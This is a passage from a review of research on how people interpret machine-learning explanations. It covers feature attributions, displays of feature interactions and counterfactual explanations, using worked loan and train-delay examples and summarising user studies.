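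The experiment does not show that a printed warning would work, because the group that learned only about the limits did so by asking a chatbot questions. That group also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the group without a chatbot. Some of the benefit may have come from spending more time or from having to think of questions, since no group had a chatbot that answered questions without mentioning limits. Time is less likely to explain the Navigator's advantage over the other chatbot, since those two groups spent almost equally long. The test came straight after the practice, so it is unclear how long the lesson lasts.

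Besides recognising the limits of an attribution, readers need the information it leaves out. An applicant who correctly says that SHAP values cannot show the effect of a higher income still doesn't know what that effect would be. People who saw SHAP values with only the chatbot that explained the limits rated the explanation as less detailed than people without a chatbot did, although both groups saw the same explanation. The full Navigator removed this disadvantage, probably because it gave people another source of information.

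### Explanations written by a language model

A chatbot can also make readers more likely to infer more than an explanation supports. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a dashboard of explanations with a conversational assistant and concluded that both worked as persuasive technology. They warn that interactive explanations can create an illusion of explanatory depth and lead people to overestimate what an AI system can do. A language model may worsen this by making explanations sound more plausible.

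In Truss and colleagues' experiment with language-model text, trust rose by 0.26 points, and 0.24 points of that rise were associated with an increase in participants' sense of understanding. The researchers did not test actual understanding, and they acknowledge the text may have created an illusion of it.

The wording of the question makes this possibility more serious. Participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works", but four of the seven charts explained only a single prediction. One showed how a patient's characteristics changed that patient's predicted risk of death. A person could understand this chart fully without knowing how the model would treat a patient with different characteristics. The text raised the ratings for these four charts by 0.36 points, about as much as for charts that described a whole model (0.32). It may have made at least some participants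 more willing to claim an understanding that the chart could not give them.

Other evidence suggests that such text can improve actual understanding. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which David Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn SHAP values into short stories. People who read the stories tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, by an objective measure, than people who saw the SHAP values. General users also found the stories more convincing in 93 per cent of cases. A convincing story can help by making the scores clear, but it could also make people more confident about things the scores do not show. To find out, researchers would need to ask participants questions that the explanation cannot answer.

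The instructions to the language model may also matter. Truss and colleagues asked for six things, including how to read the chart, what it showed in this case and what it meant in practice, but they did not ask what the chart could not show. The model sometimes included this anyway. Beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, for example, it wrote that the colours showed where the system had found an anomaly, but not why it had occurred or what kind of defect it was. Text beside Ana's loan explanation could similarly state that +15 is her score for self-employment and that another self-employed applicant may get a different one.

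## Whether people can read interactions that are shown to them

A reader who sees only Ana's +15 for self-employment cannot tell that it includes half of an interaction with her lack of savings. Developers have designed several displays that show interactions directly, but few have tested whether people can read them.

### Four ways to show one interaction

In the train-delay model, snow alone causes a delay of 4 minutes, a staff shortage alone causes 2, and both together cause 12, so the interaction is 12 − 4 − 2 = 6 minutes. If the model also includes engineering works, which always add 3 minutes, the predicted delay on a day with all three problems is 15 minutes. The Shapley values, measured from a normal day, are +7 for snow, +5 for the shortage and +3 for the works.

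A *table of pairwise scores* puts each feature's main effect on the diagonal and splits each interaction between two cells, as SHAP interaction values do.

| | Snow | Staff shortage | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | +4 | +3 | 0 |
| Staff shortage | +3 | +2 | 0 |
| Works | 0 | 0 | +3 |

Clearing the snow would save 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 minutes, which nobody could work out from the Shapley values. But a reader has to know to count both halves of the interaction. Adding up only the snow row gives 7, which is snow's Shapley value.

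The signs can also confuse people. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) computes such tables for sentences and finds that negative words interact positively with each other. Suppose "bad" alone lowers a film review's score by 3, "awful" alone lowers it by 3, and both together lower it by 4. The interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, even though the two words together lower the score. Even the developers had to guess at some entries, suggesting that "this" and "English" interact positively because the data may favour English films.

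*Group scores* avoid this problem by giving features that act together one joint score. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) proposes Archipelago, which scores a group by adding all its features to the baseline at once. "Bad" and "awful" would get −4 as a pair, and the train delay would have two scores, +12 for snow with the staff shortage and +3 for the works. To find the groups, Archipelago measures each pair's interaction twice, once with the other features at the baseline and once with their actual values. It then merges pairs that share a feature.

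Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, choose the groups by weighing accuracy against length. Their method, iSHAP, looks for the grouping with the lowest value of

(prediction − sum of the groups' alone effects)² + λ × (number of pairs inside the groups)

where λ sets the price of each pair. For the train delay, three separate features give (15 − 9)² = 36. Grouping snow with the shortage removes the error and costs λ, while putting everything in one group costs 3λ. The method therefore groups snow with the shortage if λ is below 36.

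The joint score would be +12 whether both problems were necessary for the delay or either one was enough, so it does not show how the features combine. Xu and colleagues therefore report how much of a group's effect comes from interaction. Here, that is 6 of the 12 minutes. It would be 12 if both problems were necessary and −12 if either one were enough.

A *two-feature heatmap* colours a grid in which each cell is one combination of values. For snow and staffing, the colours would stand for these delays:

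| | Full staff | Staff shortage |
|---|---|---|
| No snow | 0 | 2 |
| Snow | 4 | 12 |

Some heatmaps, like this one, show the whole prediction, and others show only what remains after subtracting the average and the main effects. If the four combinations are equally common, the second kind would show −1.5 for days with just one problem and +1.5 for days with both or neither, so the best and worst days would have the same colour.

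The fourth display adds features one at a time. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) starts with a curve of the average prediction for each value of one feature, such as predicted bike rentals by hour of the day. To explain a prediction for a winter weekend, the program redraws the curve using only weekends, which removes the rush-hour peaks, and then using only winter weekends. Readers can follow any number of features this way, but they see only the interactions relevant to one case.

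An optional view in FINCH separates the interaction from the main effect. It moves the previous curve up or down by the new feature's average effect, draws the result as a dotted line, and highlights the gap between this line and the actual new curve. If the new feature had the same effect everywhere, the two lines would coincide.

That last inference is safe only if the features are independent, because FINCH uses only cases that occur in the data. Suppose snow always adds 4 minutes and a shortage always adds 2, but 80 per cent of snowy days have a shortage, compared with 20 per cent of other days. The average delay is 0.4 minutes without snow and 5.6 with it. On shortage days, the averages are 2 and 6. Restricting the data to shortage days raises the curve by 1.6 minutes without snow but only 0.4 with it, which looks like an interaction although the model is additive.

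### Completeness and readability

With *n* features there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows much faster.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |
| 49 | 1,176 | About 563 trillion |

The last row matches the flight question that Mohammadi divided into 49 words and other pieces. Most groups may have no effect, but the rest can still overwhelm a reader. Xu and colleagues found that a method for scoring every group produced 751 nonzero scores for one prediction about bike rentals from ten features.

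One solution is to show only the strongest interactions. This requires a reliable way to find them, and Tsang and colleagues warn in their survey of feature interactions that testing each combination separately tends to produce false positives. A program that tests all 190 pairs of 20 features at the usual 5 per cent threshold will report nine or ten interactions on average even if none exist.

Merging pairs into groups shortens the list but can make the groups too large to be informative. If snow interacts with staffing, staffing with the timetable, and the timetable with the works, Archipelago puts all four in one group. In a model where such chains connect every feature, the explanation would be a single score equal to the whole difference from the baseline, which is complete but doesn't show the reader which features or interactions mattered.

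Developers can also build a simpler model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, which gives each feature a few curves, each with a condition for when it applies. In a model of bike rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

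More curves make the model more accurate and harder to read. With one curve per feature, its typical error (root mean square) was about 100 rentals. The error fell to 74 with two curves for the hour, 62 with four and 57 with eight. A model that nobody could read directly had an error of 39. The developers think that readers can take in two curves at a glance but not eight, though they did not test this.

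### Lay people and the heatmap

In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people aged 19 to 73 in the Vancouver area, none of whom had technical knowledge of machine learning. The participants imagined using AI to price a house, check their risk of diabetes, judge a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on birds. They then sorted cards showing different types of explanation by how well each would serve a purpose, such as lowering their diabetes risk. The cards contained placeholder content rather than the output of a real model.

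All the participants found feature attributions intuitive, but some assumed that the scores were causal or that the features acted independently. These assumptions usually appeared when people wanted to improve an outcome. One person said they would focus only on blood sugar if it put them at very high risk and calorie intake did not, which ignores how the two might interact.

Only a few participants could correctly interpret the two-feature heatmap, even though a researcher had gone through the cards with each of them and answered questions. Jin and colleagues do not give an exact number or describe a scored test, so the result suggests that these heatmaps can be hard to read but does not show how often people misread them.

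Two participants' comments suggest that the idea of an interaction may be as hard to understand as the chart. One person objected to a curve of house size against price because a small new house can cost more than a large old one. Jin and colleagues present this as a complaint about missing interactions, but an additive model can make the same prediction. If an extra 1,000 square feet adds $100,000 and being new adds $200,000, a new house costs more than an old one that is 1,000 square feet larger, and neither effect depends on the other. Another participant wanted to see age and blood sugar together because there was probably "some correlation between them", but correlated features can still have separate effects in the model.

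That participant also suggested that the system point out the important combinations, and other participants wanted to choose which pairs to see. Both ideas would reduce the number of charts, but people would still have to understand each one.

### People with experience of machine learning

Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five people, all highly experienced in machine learning. After a guided introduction using the bike-rental data, the participants used the program on their own to answer questions about diabetes risk, thinking aloud as they worked.

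All five participants quickly understood how restricting the data changed a curve. Some needed help when the program added more features, but everyone learned to interpret those curves too. All five struggled with the optional interaction view. Three eventually felt that they understood it, but Kleinau and colleagues do not report how many questions each person answered correctly.

The same five people gave FINCH 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and generally agreed that its charts helped them interpret interactions. They may have been thinking of the simpler curves, which do show interactions to anyone who compares them. People can also rate a whole program highly even when one of its views fails. One of the five had helped define the program's requirements and may have judged it more favourably as a result.

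The CALM developers compared CALM's curves with an ordinary curve plus heatmaps. Their 25 participants, who ranged from novices to experts, used each display to answer multiple-choice questions about how predicted bike rentals change with the hour.

| | Separate curves | Curve plus heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions | 54% correct | 34% correct |
| How long until predicted rentals fall by 50 | 40% | 12% |
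| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| 13 advanced or expert participants | 65% | 31% |
| 12 other participants | 42% | 38% |

The last row, calculated from the published percentages, shows that almost the whole advantage of separate curves came from the more expert half of the sample. The less expert participants answered 10 of 24 questions correctly with the curves and 9 of 24 with the heatmaps. With so few answers, the experiment can't rule out that the curves help beginners, but it isn't evidence that they do.

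The comparison also partly favours the curves. Participants always used them first, after instructions and five practice questions on a simpler model, and had no similar practice with heatmaps. However, they had already answered questions about bike rentals before they used the heatmaps, which could have helped them. Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation for the experts' poor results with heatmaps, because heatmaps are a standard tool in their field.

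### What claims of interpretability rest on

Developers often describe a new display as more interpretable than older ones, but they mean different things by this.

| Method | People who read the display | Basis of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Archipelago | None | Agreement of its scores with annotators' labels for texts and images |
| iSHAP | None | Short explanations and accurate predictions from adding their scores |
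| FINCH | 5, experienced in machine learning | Tasks, comments and ratings |
| CALM | 25, from novices to experts | Two multiple-choice questions and ratings |

Archipelago's developers report that its explanations are significantly more interpretable than those of comparable methods. Their evidence is that its scores match labels people had given to the material. This shows that the scores are plausible, such as a negative score for "bad" and "awful" together, but not that a reader would understand them.

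Xu and colleagues adapted a forward-simulation test by replacing the people with a calculation. The calculation mixes the features of two cases, adds up the scores each feature had in its original case, and compares the total with the model's actual output. On credit data, iSHAP's totals explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the output, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for SHAP, LIME and the method that scores every group. iSHAP's group scores therefore contain more of the information a reader needs. But people could do much worse than the calculation, because they can misread a score or forget which features belong together.

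### Whether judges agree that two inputs interact

If people disagree about whether two inputs interact even when they can see both, a better chart may not be enough to make them agree. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked judges about interactions between two inputs, such as a video and its words, in 50 items from each of five collections. The collections included questions about pictures, and videos of people who might be joking or sarcastic.

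Three judges saw both inputs and the correct answer. They rated *redundancy*, the extent to which the inputs lead to the same answer separately and together, and *synergy*, the extent to which only the combination leads to the answer. They also rated how much each input contributed that the other did not. All ratings used a scale from 0 to 5. The judges knew about machine learning and had or were studying for a graduate degree in science or engineering.

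The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers. Across all items, it was 0.43 for redundancy, 0.47 and 0.54 for the two inputs' separate contributions, and 0.49 for synergy. Within the individual collections, there was no agreement on synergy.

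| Material | Average synergy rating | Alpha for synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion videos | 1.51 | −0.07 |
| Talks that may be humorous | 2.39 | −0.03 |
| Television scenes that may be sarcastic | 2.08 | −0.04 |
| Two collections of questions about pictures | 4.97 and 4.76 | −0.04 |
| All items | Not reported | 0.49 |

The overall figure is much higher because the judges agreed that questions about pictures need both inputs more than videos do. If three judges each rated every picture question 5 and every video 1, 2 or 3 at random, alpha over all the items would still be about 0.84.

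For the picture questions, an alpha near zero may partly reflect a lack of variation, since nearly all the ratings must have been close to 5 to produce such high averages. But Liang and colleagues also report that one judge consistently treated the picture as the main source of information while the other two saw synergy, which is hard to reconcile with their published averages of 0 for the picture's separate contribution. The video ratings had more room to vary, and the judges did not agree on which videos had more synergy. Yet their average confidence in their synergy ratings was 4.48 out of 5 across all items.

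Clearer instructions may improve agreement. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023), which uses the same kind of ratings, describes agreement as quite high after the researchers cleared up judges' confusion about the definitions. Liang and colleagues also gave other judges the less abstract task of answering the original question, such as how sarcastic a scene was, from one input and then again after seeing both. Alpha for their final answers was about 0.70. The researchers calculate the interaction from the answers and recommend this method for subjective material. People may therefore find it easier to say what they would conclude from each input than to name the interaction, although they can agree on a final answer without agreeing on how the inputs combine.

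In *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans*, Ray Choudhury, Atanasova and Augenstein (2023) had three trained annotators work through 7,071 pairs of texts and mark which phrases in one text were connected to phrases in the other. The annotators also labelled whether the connected phrases were synonyms, opposites, or one more general than the other. For example, in "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking", they could mark "women" and "men" as opposites, and also "running" and "walking".

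In the part of the data that uses short everyday sentences, 24 per cent of the marked pairs of longer phrases were marked identically by all three annotators, and 52 per cent were marked by only one. Many of these differences were about where a phrase began or ended. When the researchers counted overlapping phrases as the same, the share marked by all three rose to 65 per cent. Even by this looser standard, all three marked only 20 per cent of the pairs of the shortest phrases, which were usually single words.

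When all three annotators had marked a pair, they usually agreed on the type of connection. Fleiss' kappa, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.92. The instructions made some of this agreement likely, because the annotators knew whether the texts contradicted each other and had to mark at least one pair as opposites if they did, but could mark none if they didn't. Ray Choudhury and colleagues regard the annotators' different choices as complementary reasons for the same answer, which is reasonable when either of two connections is enough for a contradiction.

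These two studies are the closest evidence on whether people agree, but their judges explained their own conclusions or a given answer, not a model's prediction. A connection in meaning between two phrases is also not necessarily an interaction in a model. There seems to be no experiment in which several people see the same display of one prediction and say both whether two features interact and whether their joint effect is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

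Researchers could add these questions to the train-delay test described earlier. Its additive models would matter here too, because five people could all agree that they see an interaction in a model that has none. Each person would also need to see more than one type of display, in varying order, so that researchers could tell whether disagreement comes from the readers or from the chart.

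## Whether counterfactual explanations serve readers better

A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, avoids some of the problems with attributions. It does not divide credit among the features, so readers cannot disagree about the division. Anyone with access to the model can also check it easily by entering the changed values and seeing whether the output changes.

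Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue for counterfactual explanations when a system turns predictions into decisions. Suppose a loan applicant learns that income and loan amount had the largest scores in a bank's refusal. She still doesn't know whether changing one of them would be enough, whether she must change both, or whether even that would work. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features where changing all of them changes the decision, but changing only some of them does not.

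They also show that a feature can have a high score without affecting the decision. In one example, three features are each 0 or 1, the prediction is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the system acts if the prediction is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the prediction is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so A₃ seems to matter most. But A₃ adds to the prediction only when A₁ or A₂ is 1, and either of those is already enough to make the system act, so changing A₃ never changes the decision.

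### The same raise for two applicants

Interactions make counterfactuals harder to use. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant earns at least $40,000 a year and owes no more than $10,000. Carla earns $34,000 and owes $15,000, so she fails both tests. Dan also earns $34,000 but owes only $5,000, so he fails only the income test.

Dan would get the loan if he earned $6,000 more. With the same raise alone, Carla would still be refused because of her debt, and paying off $5,000 would help her only if she also earned more. A program that looks only for single changes would find no explanation for Carla. She might conclude that her income is irrelevant, and Dan might conclude that only income matters.

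The correct explanation for Carla is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $40,000 and owed $10,000. She has to understand that making only one of these changes would get her no closer to approval. Dan's explanation is simpler, but it doesn't mention that his debt must stay low. If he borrows $6,000 for a course that leads to a better-paid job, he will owe $11,000 and the bank will refuse him again.

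### Necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses two ideas from the theory of causation to relate the two types of explanation. A feature's value is *necessary* for a decision if changing that value alone would change the decision. It is *sufficient* if the decision would stay the same however the other features changed.

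The difference is clearest if we add a second bank, which approves anyone who passes at least one of the two tests. It also refuses Carla. In the table, approval is 1, refusal is 0, and the baseline is an applicant who passes both tests.

| | Is the low income necessary for the refusal? | Is it sufficient? | Shapley value of the low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla, first bank (both tests) | No | Yes | −1/2 |
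| Dan, first bank (both tests) | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Carla, second bank (either test) | Yes | No | −1/2 |

Carla's low income has the same Shapley value at both banks, although a raise alone would get her a loan only from the second. Her counterfactual explanations do differ, with one that includes both features at the first bank and two with one feature each at the second. Fernández-Loría and colleagues prove the same point with an equivalent pair of models.

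With features that can take many values, Mothilal and colleagues measure both properties by degree. In simplified form,

necessity = probability that the decision changes when only this feature changes

sufficiency = probability that the decision stays the same when this feature is fixed and the others change

They argue that counterfactual methods look for necessary features, while LIME and SHAP focus on sufficiency, but SHAP reflects both. In the loan example, a low income is sufficient when its alone effect is −1 and necessary when its left-out effect is −1. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, so it cannot distinguish Carla's two refusals.

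Mothilal and colleagues tested the top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on 200 cases from each of three income and credit datasets. They tried to generate counterfactuals by changing only one of the top three features, then by changing everything except that feature. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, changing a top feature alone produced fewer than half of the counterfactuals requested, and often less than 30 per cent. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost all of them. Holding a top feature constant made hardly any difference to how many counterfactuals could be generated, so that feature was not sufficient to keep the prediction the same.

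These figures exaggerate the weakness of the top features. They compare one feature with 17. The researchers also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case, and a feature with only a few possible values cannot provide that many. Higher-ranked features were also generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. But the results show that readers should not assume that changing the highest-scoring feature will change the decision.

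Near a decision boundary, changing a low-ranked feature can also be enough to change the decision. Suppose a model approves a case if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features are 1. The first feature has the larger weight, but the total is only 0.55, so lowering the second feature to 0.49 makes the model refuse the case.

### Five types of counterfactual

Dan's explanation is true of Dan, but a reader might take it as a rule for everybody. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) show that an explanation of one person's case and a general rule are different types of explanation. They define nine properties that a counterfactual generator might have, prove that some combinations are impossible, and derive five types of explanation from the rest. The table applies their definitions to Dan's refusal, treating each test as pass or fail.

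| Type | What it identifies | Explanation for Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Something that every refused applicant has in common | None exists |
| Local necessary | Something about Dan that would change the decision if it were different | His income is too low |
| Global sufficient | A combination that guarantees approval for anyone | Enough income and low debt |
| Sceptical sufficient | As above, but including only things Dan lacks | None exists |
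| Credulous sufficient | Something Dan lacks that would get him approved as he is now | Enough income |

("Sufficient" here means sufficient for a different decision. For Mothilal and colleagues, it means sufficient for the decision the system actually made.)

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can always find an explanation, include only what the person lacks, and guarantee the new decision for anyone who meets the description. Dan's case shows why these requirements conflict. "Enough income" includes only what he lacks, but it doesn't guarantee the new decision for an applicant with Carla's debts. Adding "low debt" provides that guarantee, but Dan already has low debt.

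Nearly all existing methods produce the last type in the table, which holds only if the person's other features stay the same. Readers can easily miss this condition and apply Dan's explanation to other applicants. The people Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed made the same mistake with one applicant's curves.

Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better because they are shorter and fewer. In their example, a program that suggests outings always chooses the beach on hot days. "If it had not been hot" covers every other kind of weather. But some decisions have no necessary reason. One is the program's choice of the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. The argument also relies on earlier research about people's preference for short explanations rather than on a test of the five types.

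### What people learn about the model

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people predict a system's decisions. Their 127 participants used a fictional app that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on the number of drinks, the time spent drinking, body weight, gender and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants first predicted the app's answer in 40 cases, with feedback after each one, and then in 40 more without feedback.

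One group got counterfactual feedback, for example that John would have been under the limit with three drinks instead of four. A second group got a causal explanation, for example that he was over the limit because he had four drinks. A third group was told only that he was over the limit.

| Feedback | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
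| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Result only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who got counterfactuals predicted the app's behavior significantly more accurately than those who got only the result, but by less than five percentage points. They were not significantly more accurate than people who got causal explanations, although they were much more satisfied and trusted the app more.

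Accuracy also depended on the type of feature. In the second set of cases, people were most accurate on questions about gender and a full stomach, which each have two possible values. They improved between the two sets only on these features. They may have struggled with weight and duration because the cases included 36 different weights and 60 different durations. The improvement did not depend on the type of explanation, but it suggests that people would find "if John had eaten" easier to learn from than "if John had weighed 90 kg instead of 75 kg".

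The app's formula contains interactions, because it divides the amount of alcohol by body weight, so one more drink has a larger effect on a lighter person. But Warren and colleagues kept only cases in which changing one feature would reverse the result. Their participants never saw a case like Carla's, in which two features must change together to reverse the result, so the experiment does not show whether people understand explanations that involve two changes.

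### Single values and ranges

A counterfactual that gives one value per feature doesn't show whether other values would also change the decision. For example, an applicant who learns that they would get a loan with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000 can't tell whether $42,000 and $11,000 would also be enough. Some newer methods give a range for each feature instead, and some of these guarantee the new decision for any combination of values within those ranges.

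VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared explanations that gave single values with ones that gave ranges in an experiment with 252 lay participants. Participants answered 12 questions about loan decisions with the explanation on the screen. The questions included whether the system would approve a changed application and which feature was closest to causing a refusal. People who saw ranges averaged 9.24 correct answers, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. The explanation's format (table, sentence or chart) made no clear difference to scores.

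Much of this advantage probably came from the extra information, since single values often did not contain the answer. Of the 125 people who saw them, 45 described judging an application by how close it was to the suggested values. This is unreliable because an application can be very close to those values and still be on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

Ranges would also help Dan, because his explanation would include the limit on his debt. But they can create a new misunderstanding about interactions. Some participants thought that each range an application met improved its chances, but for Carla at the first bank, meeting one of the two ranges is no better than meeting neither.

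Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, found much less benefit. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive no explanation, SHAP values, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges for an AI's predictions of Dutch house prices. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at €50,000 less.

For the first 20 houses, participants saw the AI's prediction and estimated the real price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations, and the difference was small. The differences among the three types of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior. For the next 20 houses, participants guessed the AI's prediction, and no group did significantly better than any other.

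People who had seen ranges also relied on the AI more often when they could choose between its estimate and their own, but only if they had full information about the house. This could explain why they estimated prices better in the first task, since staying closer to the AI's prediction could improve their estimates even if they didn't understand it. The two experiments suggest that ranges help people use an explanation while they can see it, but provide little evidence that ranges help people learn how the model works.

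Men made larger errors than women in the house-price experiment and relied on the AI less. This difference in overall performance doesn't show that men and women need different explanations.

### From the model to the world

A counterfactual can be true of a model and still mislead people about the world. Suppose a model has learned that people with expensive clothes tend to earn more. It may predict a higher salary for someone if we add expensive clothes to their record, but buying the clothes wouldn't raise their salary.

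Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people confuse the two. Their experiments had 93 and 271 participants, who imagined advising a friend, Tom, on how to increase his salary. They considered nine features, including his education, his clothes and whether he owned an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI, and another learned that an AI had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also got a counterfactual for each feature, for example that the AI would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

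For each feature, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with it to earn more (a question about prediction) and whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more (a question about causes). Compared with seeing only the AI's prediction, seeing counterfactuals significantly raised the recommendation ratings but not the expectation ratings. People were more willing to recommend buying an office plant, for example, but did not see having one as a better sign of a high salary.

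The effect was small in the first experiment and appeared again in the larger second one. In the second, some participants also read a note that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not show what causes a higher salary. The note significantly lowered the recommendations of people who saw counterfactuals (p = 0.01), to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. A short warning can therefore correct this mistake, at least for a few minutes.

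Tešić and Hahn did not test attributions, so their results do not show that counterfactuals mislead people more than attributions do. Some of the people Jin and colleagues interviewed in Vancouver also took attribution scores to be causal. The counterfactuals' format may have strengthened the effect, because each one implied that changing a single feature, even an office plant, was enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual that changed several features together might influence people's beliefs about each one less.

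### Who chooses the change

At the second bank, Carla could get the loan by earning $6,000 more or by owing $5,000 less. If a method reports only the smallest change, the result depends on how it measures size. In dollars, the change in debt is smaller. But methods often divide each change by the feature's range in the data. If incomes span $100,000 and debts span $20,000, the raise is 6 per cent of the income range and the debt reduction is 25 per cent of the debt range, so the method would report the raise. Neither calculation accounts for which change Carla would find easier.

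*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an influential early proposal, says that the right measure of distance depends on the case and suggests that several varied counterfactuals are often more informative than the closest one. In practice, the choice of method greatly affects the explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applies ten counterfactual algorithms to the same credit applicant and gets widely varying explanations.

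This gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the method, usually the organisation that made the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls this power unchecked. A bank could pick the explanation least embarrassing to it, and the applicant would have no way of knowing that there were others. The paper also warns that a change in a feature may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that the model may change before the person acts.

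Even an honest bank could not choose one change that suits everyone. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a system that warns a man about his high risk of a heart attack. Being told that the system would not have warned him if he were a woman would not help him reduce his risk, but it could be the most useful explanation for someone checking whether the system treats men and women differently. The researchers propose giving each change a penalty, so that the search prefers changes that are relevant to the user. Someone must still set the penalties, which will differ between users.

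Letting readers control which features a counterfactual changes did not improve their understanding in a study of 64 students of technical subjects (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026, *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*). The students had 30 minutes to find out how a model used five features labelled A to E, and could use a program to generate as many counterfactuals as they wanted. The program's settings were fixed for one group and varied at random for another. The third group used sliders to control how readily the program changed each feature, or to exclude a feature altogether.

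| | Fixed settings | Random settings | Students' own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Self-rated understanding, 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Frustration on a standard workload scale | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they scored no better on the test, were more frustrated and felt they understood less. They also excluded features often, perhaps to make the task manageable. With about 21 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in test scores. The model was also simple, because the researchers calculated the outcome by adding and subtracting features. Sliders might be more useful with a model like the first bank's, where a student could discover that two changes work only together.

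Several counterfactuals are easier for readers to use than sliders. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an experiment by Clara Bove and others in which people understood loan decisions better after seeing several counterfactuals than after seeing one, judging both by tests and by what people said about their own understanding. At the second bank, two explanations would be enough to show Carla that she has a choice. With more features, the list would soon become too long, and someone would again have to decide what to leave out.

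Counterfactuals therefore change how readers differ more than they remove the differences. Readers no longer have to agree on how much of a refusal was due to income, but they may still want to know about different changes, and they may disagree about whether a change that works for Dan would work for anyone else. None of these experiments measured how much people agreed on what the same counterfactual meant. A counterfactual is clearly better than a score for an applicant with a specific question, such as what a $6,000 raise would do, but neither is enough for someone who wants to know how the bank treats income in general.

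## Whether different readers need different explanations

Many researchers argue that explanations should suit the reader because people want to know different things about a model. They often conflate three claims: that readers ask different questions, interpret the same display differently, and prefer different formats.

Only the claims that readers have different questions, or take different meanings from the same explanation, imply that a single explanation fails some of them. A doctor who needs the −3 for a cough but is given the +1 still has no answer to their question. If two lenders draw conflicting conclusions from Ana's +15 for self-employment, at least one of them is wrong about the model. But a person who prefers bar charts may still understand a sentence well.

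### Different questions

Readers ask different questions, and when features interact, those questions have different correct answers. In a survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) matches types of explanation to types of question. Someone who asks why the bank did not approve a loan needs a comparison with the decision they expected, while someone who asks how to get approval needs a counterfactual explanation.

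Even people who ask the same question may need different answers. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between pairs of changes, either of which would get a refused loan approved. The researchers had set their own weights for how hard each feature was to change. Workers chose the option that was easier by those weights only 36 per cent of the time. One worker, for example, preferred moving from a private employer to a government job to asking for a smaller loan.

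The researchers then interviewed 41 other people twice. In the first interview, each person made 25 such choices, from which the researchers estimated how burdensome that person found a change in each feature. In the second, people chose between a change that was less burdensome by their own estimates and one that was closer to the original application by the standard measure. They chose the less burdensome change 80 per cent of the time. The study did not check whether each person's estimates predicted their own choices better than they predicted other people's. That comparison would be the best evidence that people differ in what they find burdensome.

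A system can handle many of these differences by asking readers what they want to know. It does not need a theory of the reader's personality, which might not help anyway, because the same doctor may ask two different questions about one patient within a minute.

### Different meanings

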